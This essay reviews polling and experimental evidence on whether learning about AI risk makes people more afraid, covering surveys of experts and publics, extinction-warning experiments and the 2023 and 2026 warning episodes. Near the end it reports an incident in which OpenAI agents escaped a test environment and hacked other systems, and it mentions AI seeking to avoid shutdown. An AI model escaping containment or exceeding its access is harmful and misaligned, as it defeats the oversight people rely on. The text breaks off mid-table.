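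People can be calm about a risk without having judged it well. When Anthropic asked people how disrupted they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day, about a third of those who didn't worry about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a fifth of those who did. So the people who relied most on AI were often not worried about relying on it.

The heaviest users worried less and were disproportionately college graduates, but Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than those with a high school education or less. Anthropic attributes this gap to graduates doing more of the work that AI can now attempt. If that is right, knowing what AI can do may worry people when AI threatens something they depend on and reassure them when it doesn't.

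Young adults are another exception, since they use AI more than older people but expect worse from it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older people. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because young users could still be calmer than young non-users.

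Many people seem to like their own chatbot but dislike where AI is heading. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it, but 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin about a similar "dual sentiment", with people willing to let AI do their chores but worried about how it will affect everyone.

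Few polls test what people know about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel did in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), and found that people who scored lower were more willing to use AI, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain the result. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how well someone understands it, and probably of how much they fear it.

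### AI experts and the public

The researchers who answered Musk in 2017 were mostly unafraid, and AI experts were still more hopeful than the public seven years later. In 2024 Pew Research Center put the same questions to the American public and to about 1,000 experts who had written or spoken for AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs, as were 69% and 21% about its effect on the economy. But experts, like the public, expected AI to harm elections and personal relationships, and 39% of experts expected fewer jobs.

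Experts also have more to gain from AI than most people do. They chose the field, it pays them well, and people who thought the technology was terrible may have stayed out or left. So their optimism doesn't show that learning about AI would make an ordinary person optimistic.

Many of these hopeful specialists also take the worst case seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. According to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, three of the four versions of the question about extinction or a similar outcome had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth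 had a median of 10%. The 2023 figures were still the latest in October 2025, because AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its 2024 survey.

Hope and alarm can coexist because the two kinds of question measure different things. Consider a researcher who thinks AI has a 65% chance of doing the world good, a 25% chance of making little difference and a 10% chance of doing harm, including a 5% chance of killing everyone. She could truthfully tell Pew that she expects a positive effect and tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 5%. Someone who expects very powerful AI would also give higher odds to both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe than someone who doubts that AI will ever amount to much. Grace and colleagues' pessimists fit this explanation too, since 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely *good* outcome.

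Ordinary users can hold mixed views as well. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and concludes that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within individuals. All of them had chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed about it, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who avoid AI.

Critics doubt that the 5% figure represents the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions, which he thought were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, fewer than 3,000 answered. If people like Dietterich tended to refuse, the survey would overstate concern. Similar answers to the four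 versions of the question don't settle this, because every version mentioned extinction and went to people who had agreed to answer.

AI researchers give different answers when nobody mentions extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 of them in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that respondents described in their own words what worried them most about AI, and few named an existential threat. Misinformation, job losses and surveillance came up more often. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) overstates the finding, since a researcher who worries most about misinformation may also see a 5% chance of extinction. But if even AI researchers rarely worry most about extinction, knowing the subject well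 does not usually bring the kind of dread Musk described.

The best evidence for Musk's prediction comes from a comparison among experts. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, the least worried were those who had engaged least with the arguments about risk, as Intelligibberish recounts. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The arguments may alarm people who study them, or experts who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it. The sample is also small, and the survey measured opinions about risk more than fear.

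It isn't clear that experts are more alert to catastrophe than the public. Pollsters usually ask experts for percentages and the public for words such as "likely", so the results are hard to compare. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions, though on the narrower subject of AI that could have experiences, such as feeling pain. The two groups' forecasts of when such AI would exist did not differ significantly, but 59% of the public thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers. The public was also more likely to say that developers should never build it (41% to 17%).

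Anthropic's staff differ from the public mainly in what they expect AI to do next. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. The public was therefore nearly as aware as the staff, if awareness means knowing what AI can do today.

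Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. So the public might become more pessimistic about jobs if it shared the staff's expectations. That would partly support Musk, but expecting higher unemployment is different from being afraid, and employees who expect AI to take over most of their work have still chosen to help build it.

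### Awareness and concern in 25 countries

Comparing countries covers a much wider range of awareness than comparing Americans. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report surveys in 25 countries from the first half of 2025, with 28,333 people interviewed outside the United States. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI and 34% were more concerned than excited about it. The same two questions gave very different combinations of answers from one country to another:

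| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 41% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 70% |
| United States | 47% | 50% | 44% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 22% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 36% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 55% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 89% |

Concern tends to be slightly higher in countries with more awareness. Across all 25, the correlation between the first two columns is about 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few countries, a correlation below about 0.4 could plausibly be due to chance. Even if the relationship is real, differences in awareness account for only about 13% of the variation in concern. Japanese and German adults had heard more about AI than Americans had, but were much less worried.

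Some of this weak relationship comes from people who gave no answer. In India 26% of respondents, and in Turkey and Nigeria 20%, did not answer the question about concern. Awareness is low in all three countries, and people who don't answer aren't counted as concerned. Among only those who answered, the share concerned in India rises from 19% to 26%, and the correlation across the 25 countries drops to about 0.23.

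Wealth could explain what remains. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI. Richer countries also differ in their schools, news media, age structure and kinds of work, any of which might affect how people feel about AI. An office worker in Canada may have more reason than a farmer in Kenya to expect a chatbot to take her job.

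Trust in government is more closely related to concern than awareness is. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between concern and trust in one's own country to regulate AI is about −0.51, so people in more trusting countries tend to be less worried. Much of this correlation comes from India, where trust is very high and concern is low, and Greece, where trust is low and concern is high. Without those two countries, it weakens to about −0.35. But the relationship also holds among individuals. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group did, compared with 16% of the concerned group. This fits Paul Slovic's work on radiation, though optimism may produce trust rather than result from it.

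Across countries, greater awareness of AI is weakly associated with greater concern, but within many countries the relationship is reversed. Poushter and colleagues found that people who had heard a lot about AI were often more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Inferring from national averages alone that better-informed individuals are more worried would therefore be wrong for many of these countries, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

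### China, India and the limits of global polls

Indians had heard relatively little about AI and were not very worried about it, as Musk's prediction would suggest. But only 16% were mainly excited, while 39% were equally excited and concerned, and most of the rest were mainly concerned or gave no answer. Many may not have formed an opinion, since 35% had heard nothing about AI and another 19% did not say how much they had heard. The 89% who trusted India to regulate AI were probably expressing their view of the country more than their view of AI policy.

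China is harder to reconcile with Musk's prediction, because its people are familiar with AI and unusually positive about it. Ipsos' AI Monitor of 2024 found that 83% of its Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 80% in Indonesia, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the population. These respondents should therefore be more aware of AI than their compatriots, and they were still far more favourable than Americans.

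The difference predates the wide use of chatbots. For its 2019 World Risk Poll, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asked about 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. In China 59% expected help and 9% expected harm, while in North America 47% expected harm. Chinese optimism may come from decades in which new technology arrived along with rising incomes and better lives. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. In either case, what people tell a pollster they feel about AI would not simply reflect what they know about it.

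Only about a tenth of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed compared several countries, while 28% covered the United States alone. None of the global polls described here measured fear or knowledge of the argument that AI could escape human control. They can show that people who are familiar with AI have very different feelings about it. A country where everybody knew the warnings and stayed calm would be much stronger evidence against Musk's prediction, but nobody has looked for one.

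### How age can create a false link

Like trends over time, these comparisons do not establish whether awareness causes concern. Worried people may seek out news about AI or avoid it, and a third factor, such as age, may affect both awareness and concern.

Greece shows how age can distort the comparison. Poushter and colleagues found that 68% of Greeks under 35 had heard a lot about AI and 18% were mainly concerned about it. Among those aged 50 and over, only 20% had heard a lot and 59% were mainly concerned. Even if hearing about AI had no effect on anyone's feelings, people in these two groups who had heard a lot would be less likely to be concerned than those who had heard less, because more of them are young.

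| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 50 and over | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot | 680 | 200 | 880 |
| Concerned among these | 122 | 118 | 240 (27%) |
| Heard less | 320 | 800 | 1,120 |
| Concerned among these | 58 | 472 | 530 (47%) |

Most people who had heard a lot about AI were young, and young people were less concerned anyway. A pollster who ignored age would find that 27% of those who had heard a lot were concerned, compared with 47% of everyone else, and might wrongly conclude that learning about AI had calmed people down.

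Researchers can deal with this by comparing people of the same age, income, schooling or party. But they can adjust only for what they have measured, and polls about AI rarely measure how anxious a person is in general or what news they follow.

Age could also hide a real effect of the kind Musk predicted. Suppose that hearing a lot about AI makes Greeks in both age groups 10 points more likely to be concerned, while the overall figures for each age group stay as they are. Among the young, 21% of those who had heard a lot would be concerned, compared with 11% of the others. Among the old, the figures would be 67% and 57%. In the two groups combined, 32% of the well informed would be concerned, compared with 44% of the rest, so the well informed would look less worried even though hearing about AI had made them more worried.

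## Experiments that inform people about AI risk

Researchers can avoid the problem of age, and most other problems with comparing groups, by giving people a warning about AI and measuring how they react. This is the most direct test of Musk's prediction because it tests awareness of risk, not just awareness of AI. On average, people rate the danger higher after reading or hearing that AI could wipe out humanity. The change is usually small, and the largest changes come from studies without a control group of similar people who get no warning.

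### News stories and videos about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of threats to human survival, ran two of the earliest studies. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a pool of paid participants that Rethink Priorities also used. It ran ten surveys of 50 people. In each survey, participants read one article or watched one video, and everyone answered the same questions just before and just after. The material included television reports about the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video of Musk titled "I Tried To Warn You". Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

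In April 2023 the organisation showed seven new items to 350 Americans, again 50 for each. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rating rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

A larger rise in readers' estimates of the probability of extinction did not always come with a larger rise in concern. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on the dangers of AI, called for AI development to be shut down. It raised readers' estimates by 11 points, more than any other item, while another *Time* article raised them by about 4. Both raised concern by about 1.3 points. Each article had 50 readers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a warning can make extinction seem much more likely without making people correspondingly more worried.

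Two items from Fox News raised concern the least, and participants trusted Fox less than the other outlets. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks trust explains the difference, as Slovic's work on radiation would suggest. The subject matter could also explain part of the difference, since one of the Fox items covered the White House's response to concerns about AI.

The organisation also had people list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted their awareness as raised if they added AI or moved it up the list. By this measure, between 30% and 52% of participants in the second round became more aware. Many may only have been remembering what they had just watched.

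Neither round had a control group, so some of the change may come from answering the same question twice. Participants who are asked the question again after watching a video about AI killing everyone can also guess which answer the researchers want. The results may also be out of date. Before seeing any material, about 7% of participants in the first round and 12% in the second named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* shows that far more people now know about the danger, so a warning would be new to fewer of them.

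### The Harvard talk

What people already know seems to affect how they respond to a warning. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

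The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
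| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. They recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only stay the same or jump to the next midpoint. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

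The newcomers' reaction supports Musk's prediction, at least if a higher estimate goes with more fear. But people who had heard a great deal about the arguments did not arrive with higher estimates than people who had heard little. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, the more familiar group should have started higher. The effect may wear off. Alternatively, newcomers who choose to attend a talk about human extinction may already be unusually worried, in which case the comparison shows little about how long the effect lasts. The grouping is also uncertain, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, when some people may have realised how little they had known.

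The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who weren't convinced were more likely to skip the second, the average change would be too high. Anonymity should have reduced any pressure to agree with the speaker, but it can't have removed it. The decline among experts is based on the answers of only two people.

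### Experiments with a comparison group

The largest experiments had a proper control group, and they also found a small effect. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all Americans except for 1,500 people from the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

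People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A difference of 0.28 would result if 28% of readers answered one step higher and the rest gave the same answers as before. On a 10-point scale in the third study, the difference was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance.

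Rating AI as capable of causing harm is also a poor measure of fear. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were confusing the likelihood of a harm with its severity. When they separated the two, people rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms such as bias and misinformation. People are unlikely to have meant this literally, and many may have answered without picturing the catastrophe at all, which is roughly what Musk meant by calling the danger "ethereal".

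Written arguments had a much smaller effect in an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each of the 500 people in the main round estimated the probability that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. The average rose by 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Some people read a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It got higher ratings for being compelling than most of the real arguments, but raised estimates less than most of them did. Some of the changes in either direction were therefore probably noise.

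In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. The sample was tiny, but the result matters for Musk's prediction because people usually hear both sides outside a survey. For example, readers who learned of his warning in 2017 could also read that leading AI researchers thought it silly.

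### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test a common complaint about warnings like Musk's, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people can worry about only so much, reading about extinction should make them less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

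The extinction headlines mostly did not distract readers from AI's present harms. In the first study, people who read them thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second study, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after the correction, but it deserves to be taken seriously because it is the largest effect on views of present harms that Hoes and Gilardi report for the extinction headlines. The third study had more participants, and each rated every harm rather than one of each kind. In that study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

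*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that these results refute the complaint. Other survey data fit this view. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking. People who were more worried about any one of 16 AI problems tended to be more worried about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Some of that correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. The experiments are also better evidence of what happens when one worry grows, which the correlation doesn't show.

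However, the complaint is often about institutions rather than individuals. A reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a minister has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the results leave open what happens to regulation, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

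*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this broader argument into steps and questions several of them. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment, which draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not mean less attention to harm. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves. Survey experiments cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on what governments and companies do.

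### Experts, deadlines and real incidents

Campaigners often support their warnings by pointing out how many experts are worried. Of the arguments AI Impacts tested, this one did the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. It said experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so people may have lowered their answers towards the experts' figure, as a reader of the AI Impacts article suggested. If so, telling the public what experts think could reassure some people.

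Citing famous people also had mixed results. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July message cited warnings from Musk and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though they might be expected to like Musk.

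For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were "horrified". Catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. This is closer to what Musk predicted than any of the changes in stated probability, because people learned about the risk and reacted with strong emotion. It also fits his complaint that people would not react until they saw the danger for themselves. But Engagious gives no numbers, and the incident may not explain the whole reaction, because other parts of the message changed at the same time. In August, for example, Engagious acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, and said that AI was dehumanising people rather than making them dumber.

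*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. These experiments and the Engagious groups suggest that people listen to some authorities, and that they do so for good news as well as bad.

People may also stay calm because the danger seems far off. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, now at Syracuse University, tested this idea for job losses. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults either to a control group that got no date or to read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts taken together made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but nearer dates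 did not generally worry people more than distant ones.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of three forecasts, only the most distant one, for 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job. People may have found it more believable, though one significant result out of three may also be luck. A more alarming claim doesn't necessarily frighten people more, because they can refuse to believe it. The experiment did not test whether this also holds for claims about extinction.

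People may also find extinction less compelling than other dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

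The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked of the six themes could still have alarmed people. It also measured which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician, and someone could be too frightened or too fatalistic to do either. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead, suggest three reasons for the low ranking: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They did not test any of these. If the first is right, people may briefly feel afraid, as Musk predicted, and then dismiss the warning to get rid of the fear.

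### Whether anyone became extremely afraid

The studies used different scales, so the last column below gives each change as a share of its scale's full range.

| Study | Participants | Unwarned control group | What people rated | Average change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Existential Risk Observatory study | 500 Americans and Dutch | No | Chance of extinction from AI | +6.8 points | 7% |
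| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | No | Chance of extinction from AI | +4 to +11 points | 4–11% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | The same 350 | No | Concern, 0 to 10 | +0.7 to +1.5 | 7–15% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, first study | 3,000 Americans | Yes | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third study | 4,800 Americans | Yes | The same, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 6% |
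| AI Impacts, main round | 500 Americans | No, but some read a dummy argument | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points | 1% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | No | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points | 6% |

None of these changes amounts to making people extremely afraid. Most are under a tenth of the scale, and the only larger ones come from studies in which nobody can tell how much of the change the warning caused. However, a minority could have become frightened without moving the average much. Average concern would rise by 1.5 points if half the viewers went from 7 to the maximum of 10 and the other half didn't change, or if nearly everyone moved up by a point or two. The first would support Musk's prediction much more strongly. The Existential Risk Observatory's averages are compatible with both, though even the top of its scale measures concern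 rather than fear.

A higher stated probability is even weaker evidence of fear. Before reading anything, the median participant in the AI Impacts poll put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 11%. The same reader of the article remarked that the world would probably look different if the typical person expected odds like that. People may name a number without having thought about what it would mean for them. Participants who chose from a set of buttons also gave substantially lower probabilities than those who used a slider or typed a figure.

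Several of these studies come from people who want the public to be more worried. The Existential Risk Observatory and Soares campaign on extinction risk, and Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* argues for a mass movement, partly on the basis of a pilot in which short explainers raised concern among 100 people. Campaigners had every reason to choose persuasive material, so the modest effects are more striking than they would be if sceptics had run the studies. The campaigners' aims are no reason to disbelieve the results, and Kestin and Soares are frank about the limits of theirs.

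The researchers in these studies did not survey participants again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory's first report cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists, which would leave 3 or 4 points of the 7-point change it reported. Hoes and Gilardi barred participants from taking part in more than one of their studies, which prevented overlap between samples but meant that they never measured anyone twice.

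Outside these studies, people may hear many warnings, which together could have far more effect than any single one. The Harvard results are weak evidence against this, because the talk moved people who had already heard a great deal by only 3 points, compared with 12 for those who had heard a little. If that pattern holds outside a lecture hall, each new warning will have less effect than the one before, unless some event makes it more believable.

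## Opinion before and after major events, from ChatGPT to September 2026

Survey experiments test one short warning on a few hundred or a few thousand people. Occasionally, a real warning or incident reaches most of a country within days. If pollsters asked the right question just before and just after, the event can work much like an experiment. It is also more realistic, because people hear the news from their usual sources, along with any rebuttals, and can talk it over before they are polled.

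### What a natural experiment needs

When polls are taken before and after a major event, social scientists call the comparison a natural experiment. Nobody chooses who hears the news, so there is no control group, but the earlier answers show roughly what people would have said without it. Both polls need the same wording and the same kind of sample, and they need to be close together because opinion may have been drifting anyway. The news should come as a surprise, or people may have reacted to it before the first poll. Nothing else that would have had the same effect can have happened between the polls.

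The polls also have to be large to detect a change in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports interviews with 1,320 American adults, 652 in the second half of June and 668 in July. Each group had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the margin on the change between them was about 7. If something alarming had happened on 1 July, only a large shift in opinion would have been distinguishable from chance.

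Interviewing the same people twice measures change more precisely than polling two separate samples. If each poll has a margin of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the margin on the change is *m* × √(2(1 − *r*)). Annenberg had already interviewed 1,241 of its summer respondents in February and March. The full summer sample had a margin of about 3.5 points. With two separate samples of that size, the margin on a change would be 4.9 points. With the same people in both polls, it would be 2.7 points if the correlation is 0.7. A panel study can also show whether the people who became worried were the ones who had heard the news. Both rounds of Annenberg interviews took place before September 2026, so they can serve only as the "before" half of a comparison.

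### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement

The first period this method applies to runs from late 2022 to mid-2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

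The best measure of how the public reacted comes from Britain, because the pollster had been asking about extinction for years. Since 2016 YouGov had asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and whether the government should have realistic plans for each threat. YouGov (2023) published new results about a week after the extinction statement:

| | 2016 | 2022 | Mid-2023 |
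|---|---|---|---|
| Chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Wanted government plans for threats from robots and AI | 27% | 44% | 64% |

The rise from 7% to 17% is far too large to be chance. Even with only 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be under 3 points. The earlier trend doesn't explain the rise either. The figure had grown by 2 points in about six years, a rate that would add less than half a point in the 15 months between the last two polls.

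The other threats on the list also serve as a rough control. If Britons had become gloomier in general, more of them should have chosen other causes of extinction too, but only AI gained. One weakness is that people could choose only three threats. The 2022 poll took place in February, when the pandemic was fresher in people's minds. By 2023, some may have dropped pandemics from their choices and added AI without having become more worried about it.

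More Britons named AI, but the share who thought an event that wiped out humanity was likely in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. Nuclear war was still well ahead as a likely cause, at 55%, followed by climate change at 38% and pandemics at 29%. Britons seem to have become more aware of the risk from AI without coming to think that extinction was more likely. However, "likely" is a high bar, and someone whose estimate rose from one in a thousand to one in twenty would have given the same answer both times.

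Support for government plans rose even more, by 17 points between 2016 and 2022 and by another 20 points after that. Because much of the increase came before ChatGPT, some of the later rise would probably have happened without it. Wanting a plan is also not a sign of fear, since almost as many Britons wanted one for meteorites (62%) as for AI.

### Which event changed people's minds

The British polls can't separate the effects of the three events, because one poll came before all of them and the other came after. Between the two polls, OpenAI also released a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google and began warning publicly about its dangers. The cause matters for Musk's prediction, because a change caused by ChatGPT would be a reaction to the technology itself, while one caused by the letter and the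 statement would be a reaction to warnings about it.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before the letter, Americans polled by Monmouth were no more likely to expect harm from AI than in 2015. So ChatGPT alone had probably not made the public more negative about AI by then, though many people had yet to try it. Pew's measure of concern jumped between its polls in December 2022 and August 2023, but the letter and the statement also came out in that period.

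In the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, the share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any warnings was about 5 points higher in April 2023 than in December 2022. The extinction statement can't have caused that increase, because it came out after April. But the comparison is rough. The earlier group included Dutch people and the later one did not, and the samples were so small that chance could easily produce a difference almost as large.

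In the middle of 2023, after the warnings about AI had been on the front pages, YouGov asked Britons in a separate survey what came to mind first when they thought about AI. For 52% it was everyday implications, such as the effect on jobs and society, and for 17% it was AI's apocalyptic potential.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned by the warnings and that he wanted the public "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". His statement may not have reassured many people, because 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

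American worry about extinction stopped rising after 2023, and by late 2024 YouGov's figure had fallen by 10 points. This fits Downs's idea that alarm fades, at least for extinction. It also means we can't tell from a poll taken within days of a warning how people will feel a year later.

### The warnings of September 2026

The second episode began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped and hacked another company. This was the incident that horrified many people in Engagious' focus groups. At first neither company knew about it. Then several people inside the industry issued warnings within about a week. Landymore reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies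 to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed.

In some ways this was a better test of Musk's prediction than 2023. The warnings concerned loss of control and human survival, they came from people who build the technology, and an actual incident made them less ethereal. Musk was even one of the messengers. The timing of the polls was also better:

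| Date in 2026 | Event or American poll |
|---|---|
| August | Reuters/Ipsos asks about AI's impact on society |
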